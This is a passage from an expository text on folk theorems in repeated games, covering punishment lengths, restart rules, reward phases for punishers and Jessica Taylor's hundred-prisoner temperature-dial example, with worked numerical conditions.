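Suppose the players drop rule 3, so that the punishment lasts three rounds whatever anyone does. Then playing D instead of P brings a player 2 more in that round and has no consequences, so both players will do it. The punishment turns into three rounds of mutual defection at 1 each, which reduce a deviator's total payoff by at most 3, less than the 8 gained by deviating.

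*The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) nevertheless uses a punishment of this kind. Its length is fixed in advance, the punished player replies as well as possible, and deviations during the punishment go unpunished. Afterwards the players resume the agreed sequence where the original deviation interrupted it. The aim is to find strategies that are easy to compute, but these strategies form only an approximate equilibrium, in which players may gain by deviating, though never by more than a small amount ε.

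The gain can be small, as in the game with C, D and P. With δ at 0.99, refusing to play P in any of the three rounds raises a player's average payoff by only about 0.06, as long as the opponent still follows the punishment plan. A fixed punishment is enough if the players overlook gains that small. But if they take every gain, the threat fails in the way just described, and only something like the restart rule can make it credible.

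### Players with unequal shares

The two conditions must hold for each player separately, with that player's own v, b and c, but the punishment lasts the same L rounds for both. In the quantity game, mutual minmax gives each firm −15, compared with its minmax payoff of 0. If the firms agree on low output for 10 each, both face the same conditions. One round of high output deters cheating when 25δ ≥ 5, and the firms are willing to carry it out when δ ≥ 15/25. The agreement therefore holds when δ is at least 0.6, compared with 0.625 for Friedman's punishment and 0.8 for one-round punishments that hurt only one firm at a time.

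Friedman's construction can't support the arrangement that gives firm 1 only 3 and firm 2 15. In this arrangement, firm 2 is already giving its best reply, so it has no reason to deviate. Firm 1 can gain 4 by switching to medium output, but even one round of punishment would lower its payoff by 18, so it is easy to deter. Getting both firms to carry out the punishment is harder. Firm 2 returns to 15 afterward, so it takes part as long as δᴸ is at least 15/30. Firm 1 returns to only 3, so it requires a δᴸ of at least 15/18. With δ at 0.9, firm 2 would accept up to six rounds and firm 1 only one.

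The arrangement therefore works with a single round of punishment if δ is at least about 0.833. When c is the same for both players, the player who gets less from the agreement limits how long the punishment can last, even if only that player has a reason to cheat.

### Example 2 without the escalation

In Example 2, where the target payoff is 0.5 each, a player is tempted to play C when the coin toss assigns D. This deviation gains 1, which replaces b − v in the deterrence condition. Mutual minmax gives each player −1, so c is 1, and each round of it leaves each player 1.5 worse off than the agreed path.

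The conditions become 1.5(δ + … + δᴸ) ≥ 1 and δᴸ ≥ 2/3. When δ is 0.9, punishments of one, two or three rounds satisfy both. One round already lowers a deviator's payoff by 1.35, more than the required 1, and the players are willing to carry out up to three rounds because 0.9³ is 0.729, above 2/3, while 0.9⁴ is 0.656, below it.

One round of punishment is enough for any δ of at least 2/3, whereas the 1976 strategies failed for every δ below 1. Mutual minmax removes the imbalance that caused the escalation, because both players lose 1.5 per round and the return to the agreed path compensates them both.

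For a target ε between 0 and 1, one round of punishment works when δ is at least 1/(1 + ε). A target of 0.1 requires a δ of about 0.91, and the requirement approaches 1 as the target approaches the minmax payoff. An agreement barely better than the minmax payoff gives the players little to return to, so only very patient players will endure a punishment to restore it.

### A long game with a known end

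The promise of returning to cooperation gives players little reason to carry out a punishment when the game is about to end, so with a known last round, punishments would unravel just as cooperation does. Fudenberg and Maskin avoid this by adding a small probability that a player is "crazy", meaning that the player follows a fixed rule instead of maximizing payoffs.

The construction divides a long finite game into three stretches. In the first, the players use the strategies of Theorem 1, including the restart rule. The second is a transition as long as one punishment, during which the players finish any punishment already under way but do not yet respond to new deviations. In the final stretch, a crazy player minmaxes an opponent who deviated during the transition, and otherwise plays a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. If the final stretch is long enough, the small chance of meeting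 such a player is enough to deter deviations. The required length does not depend on the length of the whole game, so in a very long game almost all rounds belong to the first stretch.

The players in this version add up their payoffs without discounting, so the punishment must last at least b/v rounds for each player, where b is now the highest payoff anywhere in the stage game. A deviator gets at most b once and at most 0 during the punishment, while a conforming player gets v in each of those rounds. In the game with C, D and P, the rule gives 10/2, or five rounds. This is more than necessary, because the rule leaves out the −2 per round that the deviator gets under mutual minmax.

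### Four users and one server

The same two conditions appear in communications engineering. *Repeated Games With Intervention* (Xiao, Park and van der Schaar, 2011) studies users who send packets through a shared server, each choosing a transmission rate. A user's payoff is their own rate, raised to some power, multiplied by the server's spare capacity. Sending faster benefits the user directly but reduces spare capacity, which means longer delays for everyone. If the total rate reaches the server's capacity, all payoffs are zero.

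In the paper's plotted example, four users share a server with a capacity of 10 bits per second, and each can send at up to 2.5. When all of them send at full speed, they fill the server and get nothing, which is mutual minmax. This works with four players because each one harms all the others at once by sending as fast as possible. Not every game with more than two players has a mutual minmax profile.

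Sending at full speed is a costly way to punish. A user who slowed down would free some capacity and get a positive payoff, so the temptation during the punishment is to be less aggressive. Xiao and colleagues derive one inequality that rules out cheating on the agreed rates and another that rules out slowing down during the punishment. Measured from the minmax payoff, these are exactly the deterrence and willingness conditions above. They also give the same reason for checking only the first punishment round: a player's prospects are worst there, and a departure leads to the same continuation whenever it happens. (The paper's formal description of the strategies has the deviator reply as well as possible during the punishment. The inequalities, however, are those for a deviator who takes part in mutual minmax.)

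Their plot shows the lowest discount factor δ that supports the agreement for each punishment length. Beyond a threshold length, the required δ rises with the punishment's length, because the users have to be more patient to carry it out. The game with C, D and P has the same pattern, with the threshold at three rounds. The curves are calculated from the two inequalities, so they are not evidence of how network users behave.

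The "intervention" in the paper's title is a device that the network's designer adds to the system. It has no interests of its own and can send packets just to take up capacity. If it can send at up to 0.5 or 1 bit per second, the required δ still rises once the punishment exceeds some length, although with the 0.5 device it is lower than with no device at the same length. If it can send at up to 2.5 bits per second, the device and three users can fill the server by themselves, so the fourth user gets zero whatever its sending rate and gains nothing by slowing down. The punishment can then last forever, and a permanent punishment requires the lowest δ of all.

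### When the maximum length disappears

With the larger device, mutual minmax becomes a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Whenever it is one, each player's punishment action is a best reply and yields exactly the minmax payoff. Then c = 0, and the willingness condition becomes δᴸ ≥ 0, which holds for any length. The restart rule is also unnecessary, since nobody gains by deviating from the punishment.

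Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, analyses a strategy called limited retaliation in the standard case, the prisoner's dilemma with Ray's payoffs. After any defection, both players defect for a fixed number of rounds, L, and then cooperate again, whatever happened in between. Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and each round of punishment reduces it by 1, so deterrence requires δ + … + δᴸ ≥ 1. One round is never enough, because the loss comes a round later than the gain and so counts for less. Two rounds deter if δ is at least 0.62. The minimum δ falls to about 0.54 with three rounds and about 0.52 with four, and it approaches 1/2, the threshold for grim trigger, as L grows.

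In such a game, a longer punishment never makes the threat less credible, and each extra round makes it slightly stronger, but the gains shrink quickly. Going from two rounds to four lowers the required δ by about 0.1, and all the rounds after the fourth together lower it by only about 0.02.

Xiao and colleagues give a wireless example in which punishment has no maximum length even without their device. Users of a shared channel choose their transmission power, and more power always improves a user's own signal but interferes with the others. Transmitting at full power is therefore the harshest punishment users can impose on one another, and it is also what each would do anyway in a single round. In the server example, by contrast, full speed hurts the user who chooses it, because it uses up the capacity that keeps their own delays short.

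A punishment can last any number of rounds if it repeats a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, even one that isn't mutual minmax. Mutual defection in the game with C, D and P qualifies, but such a punishment may be too mild to work quickly. With δ at 0.9, a deviator who gained 8 loses only 1 per round while both players defect, so the punishment has to last at least 21 rounds, whereas three rounds of P would be enough.

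## A test case: the temperature dials

An agreement can meet the deterrence and willingness conditions without being good for anyone. In 2023 Jessica Taylor published *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* on the online forum LessWrong. Her post describes a thought experiment in which a hundred people use punishment to hold one another to almost the worst outcome possible for all of them. It started a long argument about whether the threat of punishment is credible. That depends on how long the punishment lasts, and some of the people arguing had different lengths in mind.

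A hundred caged prisoners each have a dial that goes from 30 to 100. A round lasts ten seconds, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials. The prisoners' bodies repair themselves, so the heat never kills them. Each prisoner's payoff is minus the temperature, so they all get the same payoff. If the game lasted only one round, everyone would choose 30, because turning a dial down by one degree lowers the temperature by 0.01 degrees whatever the others do.

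The prisoners nevertheless all choose 99. If anyone sets a dial lower, everyone sets 100 in the next round, and then they go back to 99. In Taylor's story one dial jams at 30 and the prisoner struggles to turn it back up. This is sensible, since leaving it at 30 would mean one round at 98.31 and then one at 100, instead of two at 99.

Taylor wrote the post as a dialogue. One character wants to punish people who made a good outcome from advanced AI less likely. The other responds with the dials example to warn where a willingness to harm others can lead.

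### From a debt to a single round

During the discussion, Taylor explained the punishment as a debt. The debt starts at 0, and every dial below the prescribed temperature adds 1 to it. Each round takes 1 off. Everyone sets 100 while there is any debt and 99 otherwise, so each violation leads to one extra round at 100. Without discounting, this deters violations, because a violator gains at most 0.70 and loses 1 in the extra round, however late it comes.

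With discounting, the timing of the extra round matters, and under this rule it comes after all the others. Suppose four prisoners turn their dials down at once and leave a debt of four. A prisoner who now refuses to set 100 saves 0.70 immediately and suffers one more hot round four rounds later. If δ is 0.9, that round has a weight of only 0.656, so the prisoner gains by refusing. With a debt of three, the weight would be 0.729 and the prisoner would lose by refusing. A higher δ only raises the debt at which a prisoner gains by refusing, to 36 when δ is 0.99. Since the debt has no upper limit, the rule is not subgame perfect for any δ below 1.

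Taylor noticed the problem herself and rewrote the rule. Her new version is the restart rule with a punishment length of one. If any prisoner sets a dial below the prescribed temperature in one round, the prescribed temperature for the next round is 100. Otherwise, it is 99. A single round in which everyone complies therefore returns the prescribed temperature to 99, however many prisoners violated the rule at once.

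### Would anyone turn the dial to 100?

Many readers could not see why anyone would punish a person who had just made the place cooler. Some put this formally, saying that the arrangement might be a Nash equilibrium but could not be subgame perfect. Four numbers are enough to test this claim.

- A prisoner who sets 30 while the others set 99 lowers the temperature to 98.31, a gain of 0.69.
- Each round of punishment costs everyone 1, compared with 99.
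- A prisoner who sets 30 while the others set 100 lowers the temperature to 99.3, a gain of 0.70.
- The others can do no worse to a prisoner than set 100, so the minmax payoff is −99.3.

For a punishment of L rounds with restart, deterrence requires δ + … + δᴸ ≥ 0.69 and willingness requires δᴸ ≥ 0.7. Any δ that meets the willingness condition also meets the deterrence condition, so only the willingness condition matters. One round works if δ is at least 0.70, two rounds if it is at least 0.84, and ten rounds if it is at least 0.965, but permanent punishment never works.

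So the objection fails against Taylor's rewritten rule, provided δ is at least 0.70. A prisoner who has to set 100 could lower the temperature by 0.70 degrees now, but the next round would then be a full degree hotter than otherwise. The prisoner complies to avoid that hotter round and doesn't need to resent whoever turned a dial down. One reader who had doubted the threat withdrew the objection after realizing that the punishment was temporary.

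The objection is right when the punishment does go on forever. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, a follow-up post, has everyone set their dial to 100 forever after the first deviation. Patient prisoners would not risk that, so the strategies are a Nash equilibrium. But once the punishment has begun, each prisoner gets −100 per round by taking part and could get −99.3 by setting 30 instead, with no further consequences.

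A reader of that post added that threatening those who refuse to punish would not help, because no threat can push anyone below −99.3. That limit is correct, but it applies to the average payoff over all future rounds, and a single round can be worse. With δ at 0.9, a prisoner at the start of a one-round punishment expects −100 once and −99 from then on, an average of −99.1. That is better than −99.3, so the prisoner takes part. At the start of a ten-round punishment, the average would be about −99.65, so the prisoner would refuse.

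Taylor's rule is also close to the best any punishment could do. Below a δ of about 0.697, no threat, credible or not, can hold the prisoners to 99. The two-player construction carries over to a hundred players because setting 100 hurts everybody at once, so the prisoners have a mutual minmax. Some other games with common interests have no mutual minmax, and bad outcomes can then be impossible to enforce.

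### The same threat enforces 31 and 99

According to the follow-up post, the prisoners could settle on any temperature between 30 and 100, although a reader pointed out that the upper limit is 99.3. For an agreed temperature T above 30, one round of punishment is credible when δ is at least 0.7/(100 − T). The table also shows how many prisoners would have to switch together to 30 permanently to be better off than under the agreement, even if all the others punished them forever.

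| Agreed temperature | Gain from setting 30 once | Cost of one punishment round | Lowest workable δ | Prisoners needed to break away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.01 | 69 | 0.01 | 99 |
| 60 | 0.30 | 40 | 0.018 | 58 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.035 | 29 |
| 90 | 0.60 | 10 | 0.07 | 15 |
| 98 | 0.68 | 2 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 99 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 |

Taylor's choice of 99 makes the example vivid, but agreements closer to the minmax payoff take more patience, as in Example 2. An agreement on 80 degrees is still terrible, yet it holds even among players who care very little about the future, because a round at 100 is so much worse than a round at 80.

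These threats are believable because the punishment is limited in length. If the prisoners could only threaten to set 100 forever, none of the bad agreements would be subgame perfect. Friedman's punishment would not support them either, because it returns everyone to the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, which is to set 30, and that would reward the deviator. The restart rule works just as well for agreements that nobody should want, while the best outcome, 30, needs no punishment.

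In the dialogue, the character who presents the dials goes further and calls punishment useless. He argues that patient players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma can already cooperate by threatening to defect, so adding a punishment that also hurts the punisher lowers the minmax payoffs and creates bad equilibria but no good ones. He is right about infinitely patient players who want to sustain mutual cooperation, but in the game with C, D and P, some less patient players could cooperate only under the threat of P. Giving people a way to punish therefore has both a benefit and a danger, and which matters more depends on the agreement they end up enforcing. A comment under the follow-up post calls folk theorems neutral because they show that both 31 and 99 are possible but do not predict either.

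### When two prisoners rebel, or one never gives in

Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection rule out only profitable deviations by one player at a time. If two prisoners set 30 together, the temperature falls to 97.62 in the first round. Even if the other 98 then set 100 forever, it stays at 98.6, which is cooler than the agreed 99. Everyone, including the two deviators, is therefore better off in every round.

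Some readers concluded that the equilibrium should not count. A stricter concept, strong Nash equilibrium, rules out any arrangement that a group could gain by leaving together. In this game it rules out every temperature above 30, because all hundred prisoners would gain by moving to 30 at once. How reassuring that is depends on how easily they can coordinate. Two people might coordinate by accident, when one notices that the other's dial is low. Breaking an agreement on 80 takes 29 people who trust one another to hold out, and with fewer, the rebels are worse off than if they had complied.

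*Milder temperature makes a hell stable* explains how a single prisoner can also undo the agreement on 99 by setting 30 in every round, whatever happens. Once the others understand that this prisoner will never give in, they expect the prescribed temperature to be 100 in every future round. Another violation can't raise it any further, so each of them does better by setting 30 too.

The same post repairs the rule by leaving room for the penalty to grow. The prescribed temperature starts at 99 − m, where m is the number of stubborn prisoners the rule is meant to withstand. If d prisoners violate the rule in one round, the prescribed temperature for the next is 99 − m + d, up to a maximum of 100. With m at 10, the prescribed temperature starts at 89. If ten prisoners are permanently at 30, the other ninety have to set 99. If one of the ninety also sets 30, the current round is 0.69 degrees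 cooler, but the prescribed temperature for the next round rises to 100, which makes that round 0.90 degrees hotter. Prisoners who are patient enough therefore keep complying.

Each stubborn prisoner that the rule can withstand means one more degree of heat for the prisoners who follow it. The repair stops working when m reaches about 30. With only 70 prisoners still following the rule, turning their dials up one more degree heats the place by 0.70 degrees, exactly as much as a prisoner can cool it by turning a dial from 100 to 30. Beyond that point, the penalties would have to rise in larger steps.

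The stubborn prisoner may only be pretending. Rasmusen (2017), in *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*, studies two players who each pick a number from 0 to 100 and earn more the higher the number on which they agree. There is a small chance that a player is locked into a single number for the whole game. Suppose both have been playing 5 and one suddenly plays 100. The other concludes that this player must be locked in, and does best by switching to 100. In Rasmusen's example, each player loses 500 in a mismatched round and the game lasts 20 rounds. Staying at 5 yields 100 in total, while one mismatch followed by 19 rounds at 100 yields 1,400, so an ordinary player gains by pretending to be locked in.

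Rasmusen finds that this is harder with four or more players, because the first person to follow the deviator leaves a large group for a small one and may end up worse off. The dial game doesn't have this obstacle, because once the penalty has reached its maximum, anyone who turns a dial down is immediately better off, even if nobody else does. The player who pretends also sacrifices little, gaining 0.69 in the first round and then losing only 0.3 per round until the others are convinced.

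### Would people end up at 99?

Even if no single prisoner would leave the agreement on 99, a group might never arrive at it. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* treats how a group could come to play 99 as a question for behavioural economics and sociology. One reader suggested that the rule might have outlived its purpose, as a taboo can outlast the danger behind it. Perhaps the place was once freezing, so 99 was a good setting and people were punished for lowering it.

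Another reader ran a simulation with four strategies: always 30, always 100, a random number, and the rule that prescribes 99. At each step an agent kept its strategy with probability 7/8 and otherwise picked a new one, favouring strategies that had earned more. All ten runs ended with everyone at 30 within 10,000 steps. Because the agents started with random strategies, the runs are evidence that such learners don't find the bad equilibrium, but not about how quickly a group already in it would leave.

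*Beyond Dominance and Nash* ranks equilibria by their critical mass, the number of players needed to adopt and sustain them. Taylor's rule has the worst possible critical mass: it needs all hundred prisoners, because one permanent holdout is enough to make the rest give up. The graded rule with m at 10 can work with ninety.

The agreement could also weaken while everyone follows it, because a prisoner who has privately decided never to punish then does exactly as well as one who would. Any number of prisoners could become unwilling to punish without noticing, and then a prisoner would gain by turning a dial down. Occasional mistakes would prevent this. If a dial sometimes slips, a prisoner who stays at 99 when the rule prescribes 100 lowers the temperature by 0.01 degrees but causes another round at 100 for everyone.

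The bad outcomes also depend on the prisoners moving at the same time. Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, study games in which all players receive the same payoff, as they do here, but only one player can change their action at a time. If the players discount the future only slightly, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them almost exactly the best possible payoff.

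If all the dials are at 30 and a strategy tells one prisoner to turn theirs up, that prisoner does better in this round by refusing, so they will obey only if refusing leads to a worse future. But that future would be worse for everyone, including whoever has to turn up a dial to bring it about. That prisoner will do so only to avoid something worse still, and so on, with the threatened loss growing by at least a fixed amount at every step. The temperature can't go above 100, so the threats can't keep growing, and nobody ever turns a dial up from 30. Patient prisoners who start at a higher temperature can then turn their dials down one after another, knowing that the others will follow and that the result will last. When everyone moves at once, a prisoner who expects the other 99 dials to be at 100 has no chance to show the others a lower dial first.

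## Three or more players: who punishes and what they get afterwards

Two players always have a mutual minmax, but three may not. Player 1's action has to combine with player 3's to minmax player 2 and, in the same round, with player 2's to minmax player 3. In some games, though not in the dial game, no combination of actions minmaxes all three players at once.

With three or more players, there may be no action profile that holds every player to their minmax payoff at once. The others then have to single out the deviator, and punishing may greatly reduce their own payoffs. Whether they do it depends on what they get afterwards.

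### Three players who always get the same

Example 3 in Fudenberg and Maskin is a three-player game in which some payoffs cannot be sustained in equilibrium. Each player chooses A or B. Everyone gets 1 if all three choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to the minmax payoff of 0 by choosing different actions, since the third cannot match both.

The three players cannot all do this to one another at once. With only two actions, at least two players choose the same one, and the third can get 1 by choosing it too. If they randomize, each chooses A with some probability, and two of these probabilities, say p and q, are both at least 1/2 or both at most 1/2. The third player gets pq by choosing A and (1 − p)(1 − q) by choosing B, and one of these is at least 1/4. So whatever the strategies prescribe for a round, somebody can get at least 1/4 in it.

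Now let m be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. In its first round, some player can get at least 1/4. What follows must again be an equilibrium, so that player averages at least m from then on. Therefore

m ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δm,

which simplifies to m ≥ 1/4. The players get exactly 1/4 if each tosses a fair coin in every round, which is also an equilibrium of the one-round game. The Nash folk theorem covers a payoff of 0.1 each, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium delivers it for any δ below 1. If the players did not discount at all, they could support it with the 1976 strategies.

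Suppose players 2 and 3 choose different actions to punish player 1. Player 1 matches one of them, and the other can then raise everyone's payoff from 0 to 1 by switching. That player will keep punishing only if it leads to a better future than switching does. But a future that is better for the punisher is equally good for player 1, the player being punished.

Identical payoffs are not always a problem. Suppose we change one outcome of the example, so that everyone gets 0 when all three choose B. The minmax payoff is still 0, but now no player can gain by switching away from B alone. All three choosing B is therefore both a mutual minmax and a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, so patient players can support any payoff above 0 by threatening to choose B forever. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, show more generally that players with identical interests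 cause no problem if the group can hold all of them to their minmax payoffs at the same time, at least when players can observe one another's randomizing.

For games in which the group can't do this, Abreu and colleagues report a result by the economist Quan Wen, who replaced the minmax payoff with a higher floor. For a set of players with identical interests, it is

min over all players' actions of (max over the members of the set of what that member could get by a best reply).

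Patient players can support any feasible payoffs above this floor and none below it. In Example 3 it is 1/4.

### A lasting bonus for the punishers

When players' payoffs can vary separately, the group can reward the punishers without rewarding the deviator. Fudenberg and Maskin's Theorem 2 does this with four rules. To keep the notation short, we assume every player faces the same numbers.

1. Everyone keeps to the agreed path, which pays v per round, until a single player deviates.
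2. The others minmax the deviator for L rounds. The deviator replies as well as possible and gets 0.
3. A reward phase follows and lasts forever. The deviator gets r per round, which is positive but less than v. Everyone else gets r + ρ, where ρ is a small bonus.
4. If any single player departs from rule 2 or rule 3, rule 2 starts again with that player as the target.

A punisher who refuses to punish becomes the new deviator and loses the bonus. The group therefore needs only one punishment plan per player, and no punishment has to last longer than the previous one.

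The punishment has to be long enough to deter the player with the least to lose. This is the former deviator in the reward phase, who gets only r by conforming. Deviating again brings at most b once, then 0 for L rounds and r after that. Conforming brings r in each of those L + 1 rounds. So deviating does not pay if

r(1 + δ + … + δᴸ) ≥ b.

As δ approaches 1, the sum in brackets approaches L + 1. For patient players it is therefore enough that

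L + 1 > b/r.

A player on the agreed path would give up v instead of r and is even less tempted.

The punishers compare two futures at the start of rule 2. Let −c be what a punisher gets in a round of minmaxing.

| | Now | Next L − 1 rounds | The round after those | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Punish** | −c | −c | r + ρ | r + ρ |
| **Refuse once** | at most b | 0 | 0 | r |

For the first L + 1 rounds, refusing to punish is usually the better choice. From then on, a player who punished gets ρ more in every round than if they had refused. The early loss is bounded because it lasts a fixed number of rounds, while the later bonus is worth ρδᴸ⁺¹/(1 − δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches 1. Patient enough players will therefore punish, however small ρ is and however painful the punishing.

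Suppose players get 3 per round under the agreement, a deviation brings at most 10, and a punisher loses 2 per round while minmaxing somebody. In the reward phase, the deviator gets 2 and the others get 2.5. Since b/r is 5, the punishment has to last at least five rounds. The next table compares a punisher's payoffs from punishing and from refusing when refusing brings the full 10.

| δ | Loss from punishing over the first six rounds | Value of the extra 0.5 from the seventh round on |
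|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 17.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.98 | 17.3 | 22.1 |
| 0.99 | 17.4 | 47.1 |
| 0.999 | 17.5 | 497 |

As δ approaches 1, the loss from punishing hardly changes, while the value of the bonus grows very large. The punishers are willing to punish once δ is slightly above 0.975. A bonus of only 0.1 would raise that minimum to about 0.995. A lower δ, about 0.93, is enough to deter the deviator from deviating again.

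As in the two-player case, punishments have both a minimum and a maximum length. At a δ of 0.98, punishments of five, six or seven rounds work. Four rounds are too short to deter, and with eight the bonus comes too late to make up for the extra rounds of punishing.

The bonus makes players better off punishing than refusing to punish, though not necessarily better off than under the original agreement. In the example, the punishers end up with 2.5 per round permanently, compared with the 3 they received before another player cheated.

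These complications are one reason to use weaker threats. Capitaine and colleagues use a stage-game Nash equilibrium as the punishment in their main statement of the folk theorem and note that minmax punishments would require a more complicated analysis.

### Which games leave room for a bonus

Rule 3 requires a different set of payoffs for each possible deviator, with that player at r and everyone else slightly higher. Fudenberg and Maskin ensure that these payoffs exist by assuming full dimensionality, which means that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, the set must be a three-dimensional solid. In Example 3 it is a line, because the three payoffs are always equal. Two-player games don't need this assumption, because mutual minmax makes the bonus unnecessary.

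Abreu and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough, namely that no two players have equivalent payoffs. Two players have equivalent payoffs if one's payoff is always a fixed number plus a positive multiple of the other's, so that they rank all outcomes, and all gambles over outcomes, the same way. If the condition holds, patient players can support every feasible payoff above the minmax level.

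Three people who divide a fixed sum in each round meet this condition but not full dimensionality. Their payoffs always add up to the same total, so the set of feasible payoffs has only two dimensions. The group can still favour two of them at the expense of the third, which is all a reward phase requires.

The proof requires a future for each player that is worse for that player than anyone else's future. If no two players are equivalent and every player cares about the outcome, then for any two players there are two feasible sets of payoffs that they rank in opposite ways. The proof collects these sets for all pairs and builds each future as a weighted mixture of them. In player 1's future, the set player 1 likes least gets the largest weight, the second least liked gets the next largest, and so on. No other order of the weights gives player 1 a lower payoff. Player 2's future uses the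 same weights, but in player 2's order. Adding a small amount of these mixtures to the agreed payoffs keeps everyone above the minmax level.

Comparing players two at a time is enough because subgame perfection requires checking only one departure at a time. First somebody deviates, and then perhaps one punisher refuses. If those two have equivalent payoffs, anything that makes the refuser worse off also makes the original deviator worse off. An earlier example by Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna shows that the folk theorem can fail when two of three players have equivalent payoffs. Abreu and colleagues also prove a converse. In games where the group can never hold two players to their lowest attainable payoffs at the same time, the folk theorem holds only if no two players have equivalent payoffs.

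Their paper also corrects a slip in the proof of Theorem 2. The proof assumes that the feasible set always contains payoffs below the agreed ones for use in the reward phase, but this fails for some agreements on the set's lower edge. A small change to the construction fixes the problem.

### Punishments that end at random

Abreu and colleagues don't count the rounds of punishment. The others minmax the deviator for one round. A public random draw then decides whether they go on, with probability q, or move to the reward phase. They repeat the draw after every round, so the expected length is 1/(1 − q) rounds. Patient players do not deviate if

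b/r < (2 − q)/(1 − q) = 1 + 1/(1 − q).

This is Fudenberg and Maskin's length rule with the expected length in place of L. In the example, where b/r is 5, the expected length must exceed four rounds, so q must be above 0.75.

The draw makes every round of punishment look the same to the players, so nobody has to track how much they have served, and one comparison is enough to tell whether a punisher is willing to continue. But an uncertain length deters a little less than a certain one with the same average. Later rounds count for less, so the chance of extra rounds at the end doesn't fully make up for the chance of an early stop. In the example, a punishment of exactly five rounds deters the former deviator when δ is at least about 0.93. With q at 0.8, which also gives five rounds on average, δ has to be at least 0.952.

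### Punishers who have to randomize

When a punishment requires random choices, the other players can't see the coin toss, so a punisher can simply favour the action with the higher payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin's Theorem 5 removes this incentive by lowering the punisher's later reward whenever they take that action. Suppose a punisher in the five-round example is supposed to toss a fair coin between two actions whose payoffs differ by 1. With δ at 0.98, a punisher who takes the higher-payoff action in the first round gets 0.022 less in every round of the reward phase. Discounted to the first round, this permanent cut is worth 1, which exactly offsets the gain, so the punisher is indifferent and willing to toss the coin. Taking the higher-payoff action in all five rounds would reduce the reward by about 0.11 per round, well below the bonus of 0.5. The cuts shrink as δ approaches 1, so they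 always stay within the bonus if players are patient enough. An action that the punisher was never supposed to take counts as a deviation.

Abreu and colleagues get the same effect by leaving the reward unchanged and adjusting the probability that play moves to a slightly different future.

In both versions the correction has to match δ exactly. A punisher whose true δ is 0.99 would lose about 2.1 from the cut of 0.022, more than twice the gain. That punisher would always choose the action with the lower immediate payoff, and the deviator could exploit this. If the same strategies have to work for every sufficiently high δ, as in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, a punisher can randomize only between actions with the same immediate payoff. This is because the total payoff difference between two actions is the immediate difference plus terms in δ, δ², δ³ and so on. If the total is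 zero for a whole range of δ, every term must be zero, including the immediate difference.

With this restriction, some punishments become milder. In one of the paper's examples, player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by mixing two actions equally, but the restriction rules this out because one of the actions always pays player 2 more. The harshest mixture of actions that pay player 2 equally holds player 1 to 3/4. Without randomizing, player 2 can only hold player 1 to 1. Apart from the higher minimum payoff, the folk theorem still holds, and its proof still uses a reward phase.

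Several punishers can do more harm if they randomize together. Suppose two guards each choose one of two exits, and a thief loses 1 if both guards are at the exit the thief picks. If each guard tosses a separate coin, they catch the thief with probability 1/4. If they share a coin toss that the thief can't see, the probability is 1/2. Fudenberg and Maskin exclude such secret coordination, as was usual in the literature. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* shows how to achieve it without a private channel when players have limited computing power. After a deviation, the punishers use their moves in the game to send each other encrypted messages and agree on a secret random seed. From then on, their actions look random to the deviator, but each punisher can predict the others' actions. In the credible version of these strategies, the punishers keep changing their encryption keys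 so that nobody could gain much by knowing one of them.

### Rewards when players see little or time runs out

The constructions so far assume that everyone sees every deviation. In Benso's *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025), players can observe and message only their neighbours in a network. After a deviation, the news spreads to everyone in a communication phase before the punishment starts. The punishment and reward phases follow Fudenberg and Maskin, with the same length rule.

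Because punishers receive a bonus, players have a reason to accuse an innocent neighbour, so the communication protocol has to detect lies. Such a protocol can support every payoff that the folk theorem covers if the network stays connected when any one player is removed. Any two players are then on a common loop, so news can reach each player from two directions, and no single liar controls both. If the news has to pass through one particular player, the folk theorem can fail. The punishment begins only once everyone knows who deviated, which can take 120 rounds in a ring of ten players, but the delay doesn't matter if players are patient enough.

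In a game with a known last round, a reward phase can't last forever, so the rewards have to come from the final rounds, for example from a choice between several Nash equilibria of the stage game. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, show that any ending works if it contains a large enough threat against every player. In one of their examples, two players in a prisoner's dilemma pay into a common fund at the start and split it at the end only if they name the same division. Since any division is an equilibrium of that last step, a player who misbehaved can be left with nothing.

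A stage game with different Nash payoffs for only one player may be enough. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, gives an example in which players 1 and 2 get 2 in every Nash equilibrium and player 3 gets either 2 or 3. The prospect of getting 3 at the end makes player 3 willing to take an unattractive action shortly before. While player 3 does so, player 2's equilibrium payoff falls to 1, so this can be used to threaten player 2. Players 2 and 3 together can then threaten player 1. Without discounting, player 2 can be threatened only in games of at least 5 rounds, and player 1 only in games of at least 19. A player who can't be threatened through any such chain gets the one-round equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game is.

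### Specialized enforcers

A group can also give the job of punishing to someone who does nothing else. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2018) compares this with having the community punish by withdrawing cooperation. Unlike the folk theorems, it takes δ as given and looks for the strategies that support the most cooperation.

In their small-group model, each of k producers chooses an effort x, which costs the producer x and gives everyone else a benefit f(x). An enforcer then chooses how much to spend on punishing each producer, and spending y hurts that producer by g(y). In a single round, the producers would make no effort and the enforcer would punish nobody.

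Under one-time enforcer punishment, the enforcer punishes a producer who shirks in the same round, and everyone cooperates again in the next. If the enforcer fails to punish, the producers stop cooperating forever. That threat is credible because zero effort and zero punishment is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Two equations give the highest levels of effort and punishment that these strategies support:

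x = g(y) and y = (δ/(1 − δ)) · k · f(x).

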